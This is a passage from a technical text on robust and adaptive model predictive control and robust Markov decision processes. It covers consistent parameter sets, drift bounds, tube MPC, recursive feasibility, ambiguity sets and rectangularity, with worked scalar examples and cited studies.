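Slow changes can also empty the set. Tanaskovic, Fagiano and Gligorovski (2019), in *Adaptive model predictive control for linear time varying systems*, simulated a mass on a spring with slowly drifting damping. They controlled it with their earlier adaptive method, which assumes constant parameters. The parameters stayed inside the prior set, and the assumed disturbance and noise bounds were larger than the true ones. Even so, the output left the predicted range at step 42, when the damping had fallen by only 3 per cent, and the set became empty at the next step. A slower drift would only have delayed this.

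One remedy is to bound how far the parameters can move in one step and widen each old constraint to allow for that drift. The constraint from a reading k steps old is widened by k times the largest effect that one step of drift could have had on the reading. Old constraints eventually become too loose to restrict anything, and the controller can delete them. If the drift bound, the noise bounds and the prior set are all correct, the set of models that fit the data always contains the current model, so it never becomes empty.

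In the scalar system, suppose that a can change by at most 0.02 per step. If the reading of 1.0 came 30 steps before the alarm, it allows a up to 1.6 at the time of the alarm, and the surviving values run from 1.2 to 1.6. If it came 50 steps before, it allows a up to 2 and has no effect. If it came only 5 steps before, it allows a up to 1.1, and the set is still empty. In that case gradual drift cannot be the explanation, and the controller has to restart or look for another cause.

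Allowing for drift widens the set even if nothing changes. In the earlier experiment, where an engineer resets the state to 2 before every reading, the expected width of the set after 100 readings was 0.02. If the controller allows for a drift of up to 0.02 per step, the width levels off at about 0.3. This width is proportional to the square root of the drift bound, so halving it requires a bound four times smaller.

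In the spring simulation, the new set-based controller kept the output within its limits for 1,000 steps. Tanaskovic and colleagues (2017) also compared it with a controller that used least squares with forgetting, in which each older error counts 0.9 times as much as the one after it. They simulated a row of three connected water tanks whose valves slowly opened and closed. The least-squares controller was less cautious and broke the limits on the water levels, while the set-based one respected them. The comparison somewhat favours the set-based controller, because the simulated drift obeyed its assumptions. They defend the drift bound by arguing that no adaptive controller can work on a plant whose parameters change faster than the plant responds, but a part that breaks can change a parameter in one step.

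A set that can grow also complicates a plan already in progress, because an input that was acceptable for the smaller set may be unacceptable for the larger one.

### Probability intervals that can widen again

A Markov decision process has a finite list of states, and each action gives probabilities for the next state. The usual way to bound an estimated probability is Hoeffding's inequality, which gives an interval whose width shrinks as 1/√N with N samples. It assumes that all samples come from the same distribution, so its guarantee no longer holds when the system changes. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) instead uses intervals that can move and widen.

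Each interval has a minimum and a maximum strength, which express how many earlier samples it should count for. After N new trials, of which k ended in a given outcome, each end p of that outcome's interval becomes

(n·p + k) / (n + N)

where n is one of the two strengths. For the lower ends, the rule uses the maximum strength if every outcome occurred at least as often as its old interval allows, and the minimum strength if some outcome fell short. The upper ends work the same way with outcomes that occurred too often. The old interval therefore weighs less when the new data conflict with it.

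Suppose an action has three outcomes with intervals 0.6–0.8, 0.1–0.3 and 0.1–0.3, and strengths of 20 and 100. In ten new trials, the outcomes occur 4, 3 and 3 times. The first outcome's frequency, 0.4, is below its interval, so the update uses strength 20 for the lower ends. No frequency is above its interval, so the update uses strength 100 for the upper ends. The first interval becomes 0.53–0.76, slightly wider than before. Counts of 7, 2 and 1 would have fit the old intervals and narrowed the first to 0.61–0.79.

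With only two outcomes, if one occurs too rarely, the other occurs too often, so both ends of the interval use the minimum strength and the interval moves without widening. For example, an interval of 0.7–0.9 with strengths of 5 and 10 becomes 0.37–0.43 after 2 successes in 10 trials. If the new probability is 0.2, the interval excludes it until more data arrive. Suilen and colleagues rely on the interval correcting itself in the long run, but they do not prove that it contains the true probability at any particular time, a guarantee that Hoeffding's inequality provides at a chosen confidence level.

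Strength normally increases by N at each update, so new data barely move an interval with a long history. Suilen and colleagues therefore cap the strength for changing systems. For example, suppose one end of an interval is at 0.95 with a strength of 10,000, and 100 new trials bring 5 successes. The end moves to 0.94. With the strength capped at 100, it moves to 0.50.

Suilen and colleagues tested their capped intervals on a chain of 30 states, where the goal is to reach the end in as few steps as possible. One action moves forward with probability 0.95 and otherwise returns the system to the start, and another has these probabilities reversed. After 100, 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 runs through the chain, they swapped the probabilities, so that the best action became one of the worst. Only their intervals led to optimal behaviour both before and after the swap. Single estimates of each probability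 and the intervals of UCRL2, a reinforcement learning algorithm, did not, although they capped these similarly. Their own intervals adapted faster with lower caps. They left out Hoeffding intervals because the guarantee would have had no meaning.

The learner could detect the swap only by continuing to try actions that looked bad. In the reported runs it followed its preferred exploration policy only 80 per cent of the time. The worst result of a wrong action in this test is a return to the start, so we can't tell from these runs whether a system with hard limits could safely learn this way.

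### When the truth is outside every candidate structure

All these repairs assume that at any moment some candidate structure is right. Suppose the real system follows 0.5x + 0.6x² + u + w, as in one of the earlier explanations of the alarm, while every candidate is linear. At a given x, the system behaves as if a were 0.5 + 0.6x. While the state stays close to 2, the consistent set narrows towards 1.7 and nothing looks wrong. When the state reaches −2, the controller applies u = 3.4 to cancel the movement it expects. The surviving models predict a next state close to zero, but the real one is 4.8 plus the disturbance, which is above 4 unless the disturbance is close to −1.

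The proof that the true parameter always stays in the set fails here, because there is no true parameter. The guarantee that the controller respects the limits also fails, since it covers only the models still in the set. A narrow set increases the risk of breaking the limits, because the controller leaves less room for error. In this example the first alarm can come too late, because the reading that empties the set also breaks the limit.

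An engineer can look for signs of why no model fits all the data. If a changed once, splitting the log at the right moment gives two stretches of data that some models fit separately. If the equation lacks a quadratic term and the state keeps moving back and forth, no single split in time works, but splitting the readings by state does. If the set empties again soon after every restart and keeps returning to the same two ranges, an unmeasured quantity, such as the load on a vehicle, is probably switching between two values. The old data are then worth keeping as evidence about one of two models. Implied disturbances that are always positive when |x| is large also point to a missing term. The recursion doesn't detect this pattern, because it allows any disturbances within the bound, so it needs a separate check.

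The designer can restore the guarantee by making the disturbance bound large enough to cover whatever the model structure leaves out. Tanaskovic and colleagues do this in the spring example, where 0.1 of the total disturbance bound of 0.15 covers the part of the response that their model cuts off. In the scalar system, a missing term of 0.05x² never exceeds 0.8 within the state limits, so raising the bound to 1.8 would cover it. But a missing term of 0.6x² can reach 9.6, and with a bound that large, no input is acceptable.

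### A decision rule for models known to be wrong

Economists have studied how to choose when none of the available models may be right. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, derive a rule from axioms about rational preference. In its most practical form, an action that leads to an uncertain utility u gets the score

V = min over the candidate models q of −λ·log E_q[exp(−u/λ)]

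and the decision maker picks the action with the highest score. This score equals the worst expected utility over all probability distributions, including ones outside the candidate set, plus a penalty. The penalty is λ times the relative entropy (a measure of how far one distribution is from another) between the distribution and the nearest candidate. A small λ expresses a strong fear that the candidates are wrong. Although the rule guards against other distributions, computing it takes only the candidates.

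Suppose every candidate model gives a risky action a utility of 10 with probability 0.99 and 0 otherwise, while a safe action always gives 9. The risky action scores 9.83 when λ = 10, so it is chosen, but only 4.60 when λ = 1, so the safe action is chosen instead. As λ grows without limit, an action's score approaches its lowest expected utility among the candidates, which is 9.9 for the risky action. Choosing by that value is the ordinary robust approach, which Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues classify as neutral towards misspecification. It hedges between the candidates, but when they all agree, it relies on their shared prediction.

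The rule does not protect a controller whose models have hard disturbance bounds, because the penalty is infinite for any distribution that gives positive probability to an outcome impossible under every candidate. If the only surviving candidate is a = 1.1 with a bound of 1.2, then after u = −3.74 a state above 4 is impossible, and the rule ignores it for every λ, although a = 2 could lead to 4.06. The rule is therefore mainly useful with unbounded disturbances, such as Gaussian ones, where every candidate gives large errors at least a small probability.

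It also leaves open how to choose λ. In *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, Lanzani (2025) lets the concern for misspecification weaken when some model explains past observations well, and shows that this leads to cycles in behaviour. A controller that adjusted λ this way would become more cautious after an alarm and less cautious during a long stretch of good predictions, so an abrupt change after such a stretch would come when it was least cautious.

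## How can one controller keep every surviving model within limits?

After the alarm in the scalar system, every value of a between 1.2 and 2 still fits the reading of 3.4. Any input between −6 and −3.8 then keeps the next state within its limits, whichever value is right. But the controller also needs an acceptable input at every later step, so it has to plan ahead for all the surviving models at once.

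### Planning against every model and every disturbance

In ordinary MPC, the controller uses one model to choose inputs for the next N steps, applies the first input, measures the state and plans again. Robust MPC chooses the inputs by solving a min-max problem instead. The controller considers only plans that respect the limits for every combination of surviving model and allowed disturbance, and picks the one with the lowest worst-case cost over those combinations.

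A fixed list of inputs is not enough, even if a is known to be 2. A disturbance of 1 then adds 1 to the next state, 2 to the state after that and 4 to the third. Over three steps, disturbances alone can shift the state by up to 7 in either direction. The limits are −4 and 4, so no list of three inputs is safe. Letting each input depend on the state measured just before it solves this problem, so the plan has to consist of rules that give an input for each state.

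The most general plan has a separate input for every possible history. For a linear system, the plan only needs to branch on the extreme cases. The scalar system has four at each step, from the two extreme disturbances and the two extreme values of a, so ten steps give over a million histories. The number grows faster with more states, since a box of disturbances on six states has 64 corners. *Tube-enhanced Multi-stage MPC for Flexible Robust Control of Constrained Linear Systems* (2020) describes a compromise that branches for the first few steps and uses a tube, which takes less computation, for the rest of the plan.

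### How a tube works

A tube becomes cheap to compute once the designer fixes the form of the rules:

u = K·x + v

The feedback gain K stays the same throughout the plan, and the controller chooses a correction v for each step. In the scalar system, take K = −1.6, which cancels the movement predicted by the midpoint of the surviving values. The next state is then (a − 1.6)x + v + w, and a − 1.6 lies between −0.4 and 0.4. With v = 0,

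|x(t+1)| ≤ 0.4·|x(t)| + 1

From x = 3.4, the next three states are within 2.36, 1.94 and 1.78 of zero, and the bound tends to 1.67. These intervals form the tube, and the controller needs only their end points. The first input is −5.44, within the limit of 6, and no later input exceeds 3.8 in size.

The interval from −1.67 to 1.67 is a robust invariant set. Once the state is inside, the rule u = −1.6x keeps it there under every surviving model and every allowed disturbance. The interval from −3.75 to 3.75 is also invariant, and is the largest in which this rule keeps the input within its limit. This larger interval can serve as the terminal set, in which every plan must end. If the last interval of a plan lies inside it, the controller could follow u = −1.6x from then on without breaking a limit, so it does not have to plan any further.

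A larger terminal set lets the controller find plans from more states. *Adaptive Model Predictive Safety Certification for Learning-based Control* (2021) enlarges the terminal set during operation using the tubes from problems the controller has already solved.

The corrections v let the controller do more than return the state to zero. Each plan contains a nominal path z, which is the path the state would follow under the midpoint model with no disturbance, and a radius s for the tube around it. With K = −1.6 they obey

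z(t+1) = v(t)

s(t+1) = 0.4·(|z(t)| + s(t)) + 1

To keep the real state between −4 and 4, the nominal path must stay between −(4 − s) and 4 − s. Control engineers call these reduced limits tightened constraints. The input also needs a margin, of 1.6s, because the feedback reacts to deviations of up to s.

Uncertainty about a tightens the limits, which lowers the highest value around which this controller can hold the state permanently. With a anywhere from 1.2 to 2, that value is 1.4, where the tube's radius is 2.6 and the tube just touches the limit. After the reading of −0.04 narrows the range of a to 1.29–1.88, it rises to about 1.8. If a were known exactly, it would be 3.

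### Rigid tubes and tubes that change size

The simplest tubes are rigid, with a cross-section that the designer computes once, before operation. *Parallel Explicit Tube Model Predictive Control* (2019) uses the standard control law for them, u = v + K(x − z), which corrects the planned input v according to the deviation of the state x from the nominal path z. The controller plans only the nominal path, so its optimisation problem is about as large as in ordinary MPC. A controller that stops optimising early still keeps its guarantee if, from every permitted state, some input keeps the next state within limits whatever the disturbance.

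To cover an uncertain a, a rigid tube has to treat the model error as an extra disturbance. This error is largest at the state limit, where it is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Adding the ordinary disturbance of 1 gives the tube a radius of 2.6 at every step, so the nominal path must stay between −1.4 and 1.4. The tube allows for the same model error even when the state is close to zero, where the actual error is tiny.

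In a homothetic tube, the cross-sections have a fixed shape, but the controller plans the centre and size of each one. The intervals from 3.4 above are an example, with a radius that falls from 2.36 towards 1.67. With several states, a flexible tube moves each face of the cross-section separately, so its shape can also change.

### One algorithm in full

Lorenzen and colleagues combine a homothetic tube with the consistent set. Before operation, the designer chooses a gain K that stabilises every model in the prior set, a shape for the cross-sections, and a terminal set that is valid for every model in the prior set. The controller then repeats four steps:

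1. Measure the state.
2. Use the latest transition to shrink the consistent set and to correct a point estimate, which is a single best guess of the parameters.
3. Choose the centres and sizes of the cross-sections and the corrections v so that the predicted cost under the point estimate is as low as possible. The first cross-section must contain the measured state. Each later one must contain every state that can follow from the one before, under every model in the consistent set and every allowed disturbance. All of them, and the inputs they lead to, must respect the limits, and the last must lie in the terminal set.
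4. Apply u = K·x + v, using the first correction.

Step 3 contains a condition that must hold for infinitely many models. Because the model is linear in the parameters, the controller only has to bound the maximum of one linear function over the consistent set for each pairing of a corner of one cross-section with a face of the next. Finding each maximum is a linear program. By linear programming duality, the maximum stays below its bound exactly when certain non-negative multipliers exist, so the controller adds these multipliers to the variables it optimizes. Step 3 then becomes a single quadratic program, which standard software can solve.

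After each transition, the point estimate moves in the direction that would have reduced the prediction error, with step size μ. In the scalar system μ must be below 1/16, so this example uses 0.05. The designer's estimate of 0.5 predicted a state of 1, but the sensor read 3.4, so the new estimate is 0.5 + 0.05 × 2 × 2.4 = 0.74. The data have already ruled out 0.74, but Lorenzen and colleagues prove that the squared prediction errors caused by the wrong estimate add up to at most the sum of the squared disturbances, plus a constant that depends on the initial estimate. From this they derive a bound on how far disturbances can drive the state over time.

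A poor estimate cannot cause a limit violation, because it only affects which of the acceptable inputs the controller prefers. If the cost depends only on how close the next state is to zero, a controller with an estimate of 0.74 would prefer an input of −2.5 at x = 3.4, but the constraints make it use −3.8. The controller can also project the estimate onto the current consistent set, which gives 1.2 and an input of −4.08. With that input, the next state can reach 3.72 if a is 2.

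The alternative is to minimise the worst-case cost. In this example it gives −5.44, with a next state of at most 2.36. Lu and Cannon do this with a flexible tube in *Robust Adaptive Tube Model Predictive Control* (2019). Disturbances never stop, so the worst-case cost over an unlimited future is infinite. They therefore count only the part of each predicted bound that exceeds a level the system can always settle to, and they lower that level as the consistent set shrinks.

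Parsi, Iannelli and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control with Worst-Case Cost*, compared a worst-case cost with one based on a central estimate on 200 randomly generated stable systems. The worst-case version tracked better in the worst case on every reference path they tried, and better on average on some. But it generally used smaller inputs, so it learned less about the system.

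### Why the controller always finds another plan

The algorithm is recursively feasible, meaning that if step 3 has a solution now, it will have one at every later time. To prove this, suppose the controller has found cross-sections X₀ to X_N and applies the first input. The true model belongs to the consistent set, so the next measured state lies in X₁. The controller can then drop X₀, keep the rest of the plan, and add one more step with u = K·x at the end. The terminal set is chosen so that this extra step also ends inside it.

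This shifted plan is safe for every model in the old consistent set, and so for every model in the new set, which lies inside the old one. It may not be the best plan, but it shows that a safe plan exists. In the scalar system, the plan from 3.4 guarantees states within 1.94 at the second step and 1.78 at the third, and these bounds still hold after the reading of −0.04. A new plan improves on it, since with a between 1.29 and 1.88 the bound under u = −1.6x tends to 1.44.

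Other designs rely on similar nesting. In *Safe Navigation with Zonotopic Tubes* (2025), each newly learned tube lies inside the previous one. *Linear robust adaptive model predictive control* (2019), by Köhler, Andina and colleagues, centres the tube on the midpoint of the consistent set. This midpoint moves as the set shrinks, so they have to prove that the new tube still fits inside the old one. Their proof works for a cube of parameters that shrinks equally in all directions, and they leave open whether it extends to a box whose sides shrink separately.

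When the sets are estimated statistically, the guarantee is only probabilistic. *Self-Tuning Tube-based Model Predictive Control* (2022) proves feasibility if the estimated sets contain the true parameter. *Learning-based Rigid Tube Model Predictive Control* (2023) learns the disturbance set from data and proves, with a stated confidence, that the next step's optimization problem is feasible with at least a given probability. This guarantee covers a single step, so it weakens over a long run.

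### What robustness costs in tube size and computing time

Köhler and colleagues keep the computation small by describing the whole tube with a single radius, even in systems with many states. For the scalar system their rule is the formula for s above. They compared it with other tubes on a simulated mass on a spring with uncertain stiffness and damping, planning 14 steps ahead:

| Tube | Variables | Inequalities | Size after 14 steps |
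|---|---|---|---|
| Homothetic, from Lorenzen and colleagues | 18,173 | 18,228 | 0.75 |
| Flexible, from Lu and Cannon | 266 | 1,092 | 0.83 |
| Single radius, from Köhler and colleagues | 30 | 1,092 | 0.87 |
| Single radius, simplified | 30 | 336 | 2.48 |
| None (ordinary MPC) | 14 | 84 | – |

The homothetic tube takes so much computation because of its multipliers. Replacing it with a tube described by a single radius made the tube 16 per cent larger but cut the number of variables by a factor of about 600. The simplified version, which bounds the parameter error more crudely, shows that this saving has limits. Köhler and colleagues stress that the trade-off depends heavily on the problem. The number of inequalities in their method also doubles with each additional uncertain parameter, so a system with ten parameters would need a different method.

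Updating the consistent set added about 2 per cent to the computing time, and the controller tracked its target much better than it did with a fixed set.

In *Adaptive Model Predictive Control with Robust Constraint Satisfaction* (2017), an early version of Lorenzen, Allgöwer and Cannon's homothetic algorithm took an average of 1.5 seconds per step for a system with two states and three unknown parameters. Lu and Cannon's flexible tube took 0.013 seconds on almost the same system. Differences in computers and solvers would hardly account for a factor of more than 100. In Lu and Cannon's simulation, the volume of the consistent set had fallen by 74 per cent after the first step and 87 per cent after the tenth, so most of the benefit came early.

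### Nonlinear systems and gains that change

Buerger and Cannon (2026), in *Robust adaptive NMPC using ellipsoidal tubes*, treat nonlinear models whose unknown parameters multiply known functions, such as the scalar system with an unknown coefficient on x². Their controller simulates its current plan, linearizes the system around that path, and bounds the linearization error. It adds this error to the parameter error and the disturbance, encloses the result in a tube of ellipsoids, and solves for a better plan. If the new linearization leaves no solution, the controller moves back towards the last plan that worked, in steps that halve each time. A solution therefore always exists, even if there is only time for one round of improvement.

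One round took 0.05 seconds with two states and two parameters, and 11 seconds with twelve of each. Ellipsoids were about as close to optimal as box-shaped tubes, whose computing time grew exponentially with the number of states. Eleven seconds is far too slow for controlling a vehicle or a robot arm, but may be fast enough for a chemical plant.

In *Data-Driven Sparse Identification and Robust Tube-Based Predictive Control for Multivariable Chaotic Systems*, Razani (2026) instead learns a nonlinear model once, uses feedback to cancel its nonlinear part, and controls the remaining linear system with a rigid tube that covers the model error. In simulation, a chaotic system stayed inside the tube for all 20,000 controlled steps, and the input peaked at 70 per cent of its limit. The worst-case calculation could not rule out the input reaching its limit, so the evidence that it stays below comes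 only from the simulation. The training data were also free of noise, which makes the model error unusually small.

Most tube designs for linear systems with uncertain parameters need one gain that works for the whole prior set, and such a gain may not exist. *Adaptive Tube MPC* (Dey and Bhasin, 2026) drops this requirement and recomputes the gain, the terminal set and the shape of the tube for the current estimate. It treats the remaining parameter error as a disturbance that the terminal set must absorb. This has no advantage in the scalar system, where both approaches fail once the range of a is wider than 1.5, but with several states it can handle parameter sets for which no common gain exists. If the recomputed problem has no solution, the controller returns to the previous estimate and gain. *Output Feedback MPC with Adaptive Tubes* (2026) extends adaptive tubes to systems where the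 controller measures only some outputs instead of the full state.

### What an alarm does to the guarantee

Recursive feasibility depends on the true model being in the consistent set and on each new set lying inside the last. If an alarm leaves the set empty, the first condition has failed. The replacement set then breaks the second, because it contains models that the old plan never covered. The state may also lie outside the old tube, and the old gain and terminal set may no longer work.

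All of this happens in the scalar system. The state is 3.4, but the designer's plan allowed for at most 2. If a is 2, the designer's gain of −0.5 lets the state grow by half at every step. Returning to the previous set-up, as Dey and Bhasin's controller does, cannot help, because the data have ruled out the model behind it. The controller needs a new gain, a new terminal set and a new plan from the current state. It can find them here, since u = −1.6x works from 3.4.

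With a weaker actuator, whose input had to stay between −3 and 3, one controller could not keep every surviving model within limits. The input limit would be no problem under the designer's model, because even without any input the state never exceeds 0.5 × 4 + 1 = 3 after one step. But at x = 3.4 with a = 2, full braking gives a next state between 2.8 and 4.8, so no plan from there can guarantee that the state stays within the limit of 4.

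Recomputing the gain and the tube's shape for an updated parameter set also takes time. In Buerger and Cannon's tests, it took about 0.05 seconds with two states but more than 100 seconds with eight. For larger systems, the designer would have to compute gains for several plausible parameter sets in advance.

### Preparing for an alarm

The safest preparation is to plan with a wide set of models from the start. Suppose the actuator again has its original limits of −6 and 6, and the designer had allowed a to be anything from 0.5 to 2. The rule u = −1.25x keeps the next state within 0.75|x| + 1, so a state between −4 and 4 stays there under all these models. At x = 2 the input would have been −2.5 instead of 0, and the same disturbance would have led to 0.9 instead of 3.4. The reading would still have narrowed a to between 1.2 and 2, which is inside the original range, but without raising an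 alarm.

This reduces performance because the tube fills the whole permitted range, so the controller can only steer towards zero. With a wider set of models, there may be no safe input. If a can lie anywhere between 0.4 and 2, for example, no input at x = 4 is safe under every model. Köhler and colleagues describe some earlier designs that keep a fixed uncertainty set for the constraints and update only the model in the cost function. Such a controller stays feasible however the estimate changes, but it never becomes less conservative.

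A less costly option is to reserve a margin. The controller plans with the narrow model, but chooses each input so that the next state stays in a region from which the wide-set rule could take over, whichever of the wide set's models is true. In the scalar system this region is the whole range from −4 to 4, and at x = 2 the requirement restricts the input to between −4 and −1. An acceptable input always exists, because u = −1.25x is one. The three designs compare as follows:

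| Models covered by the constraints | Highest value around which the controller can hold the state if a = 0.5 | If a is suddenly 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 only | 3 | the next state can reach 10 |
| 0.5 for the plan, 0.5 to 2 for the next state | about 0.6 | the state stays within limits |
| 0.5 to 2 throughout | 0 | the state stays within limits |

Even the protection that gives up less performance loses most of it, because a jump from 0.5 to 2 is large compared with the limits. A smaller possible jump would need a smaller margin.

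Lorenzen and colleagues allow for slow changes by planning as if the consistent set grows at every future step by the most the parameters can drift, though never beyond the prior set. Growth in the real set then causes no trouble, because the previous plan already allowed for it. They simulated parameters that moved by at most 0.01 per step. To cover a sudden jump in the same way, the designer would have to set the drift bound as large as the jump, and the plan would then use the full prior set from the next step on.

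If the designer has made no such preparation, the controller can soften the state limits after an alarm. It may then plan to exceed a limit, but a heavy penalty makes it do so only when necessary and by as little as possible. The planning problem then always has a solution, but that solution no longer guarantees that the state stays within the original limits. With the weak actuator at x = 3.4, the controller would apply −3 and accept a possible excess of 0.8. If a is 1.2, the next state is between 0.1 and 2.1, which is within the limits. If a is 2, the state goes to 3.8, 4.6 and 6.2 even without further disturbances, because the actuator is too weak to bring it back. Softening therefore suits limits that protect comfort or efficiency, where a brief excess does little harm.

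## How does one plan when the uncertainty is about probabilities?

A tube needs a hard bound on the disturbance. If the disturbance is Gaussian, or if the world model assigns probabilities to discrete outcomes, such as a pump failing or continuing to run, usually no plan can rule out every bad outcome. The planner then compares plans by their average result. After an alarm, the surviving models assign different probabilities to the same outcomes, so a plan with a good average under one model may have a poor average under another.

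This kind of planning usually uses a Markov decision process, which has a finite list of states, probabilities for the next state, and a reward at each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is the expected sum of its future rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1 and makes distant rewards count for less.

### The robust Bellman equation

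A planner that knows the probabilities can find the best policy from the Bellman equation. Let V(s) be the best achievable value from state s, r(s, a) the reward for taking action a there, and p(s′) the probability that s′ comes next:

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ p(s′)·V(s′) ]

In a robust Markov decision process, the planner knows only that p belongs to an ambiguity set P(s, a). This can be the set of probabilities that the data have not ruled out, or a set of intervals that widen after a change, like those of Suilen and colleagues. The planner rates each action by its worst case:

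V(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of [ r(s, a) + γ · Σ p(s′)·V(s′) ]

Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, and Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, developed this approach at about the same time. Iyengar proved that the solution V is the highest value that any policy can guarantee, and that considering only deterministic policies that depend on the current state alone does not lower this value. The proof assumes rectangularity, which means that the worst case for one state and action does not restrict the worst case for another.

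To solve the equation, planners start from any guess for V, compute the right-hand side for every state, use the result as the next guess, and repeat. To see why this converges, suppose two guesses differ by at most 1 at every state. For any fixed p, the two averages Σ p(s′)·V(s′) differ by at most 1, and multiplying by γ reduces this to at most γ. Taking the minimum over the same set of probabilities, and then the maximum over the same actions, cannot increase the difference. Each round therefore multiplies the largest error by at most γ. At γ = 0.9, 22 rounds cut the error to at most a tenth, whatever the ambiguity sets are.

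The only extra work in robust planning is finding the inner minimum. Iyengar shows that for several common kinds of ambiguity set, a planner can do this by sorting the next states by value and making one pass through the list. In tests on random problems with 500 states and ten actions, the robust and ordinary calculations both took about 150 rounds, but the robust one took 8.8 seconds and the ordinary one 4.7. With 2,000 states, they took 650 and 136 seconds.

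### A risky action and a safe one

Suppose the planner has to choose between two actions. The risky one leads to one of three outcomes, worth 10, 5 and −20, counting all later rewards. Their estimated probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the risky action is worth 7 + 1 − 2 = 6 on average. The safe action is always worth 4. An ordinary planner takes the risky one.

Now suppose the absolute errors in the three probabilities can sum to at most 0.2. In the worst case, 0.1 of the probability moves from the best outcome to the worst, which gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The risky action is then worth 3, so the robust planner takes the safe one. If the errors can sum to at most ψ, then in the worst case ψ/2 of the probability moves across the gap of 30 between the best and worst outcomes, and the risky action is worth 6 − 15ψ. The planner's choice changes at ψ = 2/15, or about 0.133.

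The radius ψ depends on how often the system has tried the risky action. Petrik and Russell (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, analyse the usual way of setting it, which relies on a bound by Weissman and colleagues from 2003. If an action has S possible outcomes and the estimates are the observed frequencies in n trials, then

P(total difference ≥ ψ) ≤ (2^S − 2) · exp(−nψ²/2)

The total difference is twice the largest error in the probability of any group of outcomes. For a single group, by Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the observed frequency exceeds the true probability by ψ/2 or more is at most exp(−nψ²/2). Adding this up over the 2^S − 2 groups other than the empty group and the group of all outcomes shows that the chance of a total difference of ψ or more is at most (2^S − 2)exp(−nψ²/2).

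With three outcomes, ψ = 2/15 and 95 per cent confidence, n is 112.5 × ln 120, or about 540 trials. If the frequencies stay at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a robust planner with fewer than n trials takes the safe action. If it always takes the safe action, it never collects the trials it lacks. A planner that recalculates after every trial needs a confidence sequence, which requires even more data.

### Why the usual sets are larger than necessary

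Petrik and Russell point out that a confidence region protects the planner for every possible policy and every list of outcome values at once, although the planner needs protection only for the policy it will use. In the example the outcome values are known, so a lower bound on the probability-weighted average of 10, 5 and −20 is enough. Hoeffding's inequality gives such a bound without the factor 2^S − 2, and the bound reaches 4 after about 340 trials.

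Other constructions need even fewer trials. Iyengar recommends sets based on relative entropy, with a radius derived from how the estimates behave in large samples. A Bayesian planner can start from a flat prior, which treats all combinations of probabilities as equally likely, and compute the value that the risky action exceeds with 95 per cent posterior probability.

| How the planner protects itself | Trials before it takes the risky action |
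|---|---|
| Total absolute difference, Weissman bound | about 540 |
| Hoeffding's inequality for this action's average only | about 340 |
| Relative entropy | about 140 |
| Bayesian lower bound for this action's average only | fewer than 100 |

The smaller numbers depend on stronger assumptions. The confidence level of the relative entropy set is accurate only for large samples, and the Bayesian guarantee depends on the prior. Both limitations matter most for rare outcomes. If the −20 outcome did not occur in 20 trials, the observed frequencies give it probability zero, and so does every distribution within a finite relative entropy distance of them. The Weissman set still includes distributions that give it a positive probability.

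When a problem has many steps, the values V of the outcomes depend on the ambiguity set, and the smallest adequate set depends on V. Petrik and Russell handle this circularity by iterating. Their algorithm starts with a guess for V, builds sets just large enough to be safe for it, and solves the robust problem. If the sets are not safe for the resulting V, the algorithm adds that V to its list of guesses and enlarges the sets to be safe for every guess on the list.

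The waste grows with the size of the problem. For 100 states and ten actions, the standard formula calls for about 8,900 trials of every action in every state to reach a radius of 2/15. If the designer knows that each action can lead to at most three states, the number falls to about 1,350. Petrik and Russell also derive a much smaller set for cases where the planner already knows how the states rank by value. With that set, about 1,630 trials would be needed even if every state could follow every other.

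Iyengar compared robust and ordinary policies in simulated stopping problems, where the decision maker can either collect a reward and stop or pay to continue. At 95 per cent confidence, the robust policy earned about 15 per cent less than the ordinary one if the estimated probabilities were exactly right, but its worst-case reward was more than 2.5 times as high. Iyengar thinks the loss was small because the two policies differed in only a few critical states. The problems were randomly generated and the probabilities were estimated from long records, so these results are weak evidence about a planner that has few data just after an alarm.

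### When every action has the same worst case

With few data, the ambiguity sets are wide, and several actions can have equally bad worst cases. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two states. The system starts in a state without rewards and tries to reach one with a reward of 1 per step, from which it falls back half the time. One action reaches the rewarding state with probability ξ and the other with probability 2ξ, where ξ is between 0 and 0.5. In the worst case, ξ = 0, neither action ever succeeds, so both have a worst-case value of 0 and the robust Bellman equation does not favor either. But the second action is better for every other ξ. At ξ = 0.25 and γ = 0.9, it is worth 4.5 and the first is worth 2.9.

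Abate and colleagues call a policy best-effort if no other policy does at least as well under every model in the set and better under at least one. They prove that a policy that is both robustly optimal and best-effort always exists, and they compute one with little more work than ordinary robust planning. Requiring the policy to be best-effort only breaks ties among robustly optimal policies, so the worst-case guarantee stays the same. In the risky-or-safe example, this requirement changes nothing at a radius of 0.2, where the safe action has the better worst case. At a radius of 2/15, both worst cases are 4, and the risky action is chosen because it is never worse than the safe one and sometimes better.

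### When one hidden cause links several states

The robust Bellman equation takes the worst probabilities separately for each state and action. This can combine probabilities that no single model would give.

Suppose a boat has to pass a shallow stretch of river and then a low bridge. If the water is high, it gets over the shallows with probability 0.9 and under the bridge with probability 0.5. If the water is low, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.9. Arriving is worth 10, getting stuck is worth 0, and going by road is worth 4. At either water level the boat arrives with probability 0.45, so the river is worth 4.5 and is better than the road. A planner with rectangular sets uses a probability of 0.5 for both the shallows and the bridge, because it allows for water that is low at the shallows and high at the bridge. It therefore values the river at 2.5 and goes by road.

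Iyengar gives a more extreme example, an urn containing 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, reveals whether it is green, and later reveals its exact colour. The chance of red is 1/3 whatever the proportions. With a rectangular set, the planner can assume that all 60 balls are green when working out the chance that the ball is not green, and that all 60 are blue when working out the chance that a non-green ball is red. Both chances are then 1/3, so the chance of red appears to be only 1/9.

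The surviving models of a physical system are nearly always linked like this. In the scalar system the unknown a is the same in every state, but rectangular sets allow a = 1.2 in one state and a = 2 in another. The tube in the previous section makes the same simplification, since each cross-section covers every surviving model, whichever model determined the previous one. Under the rule u = −1.6x this doesn't widen the tube, because a = 2 at every step produces the widest tube anyway, but it can change a decision, as in the boat example.

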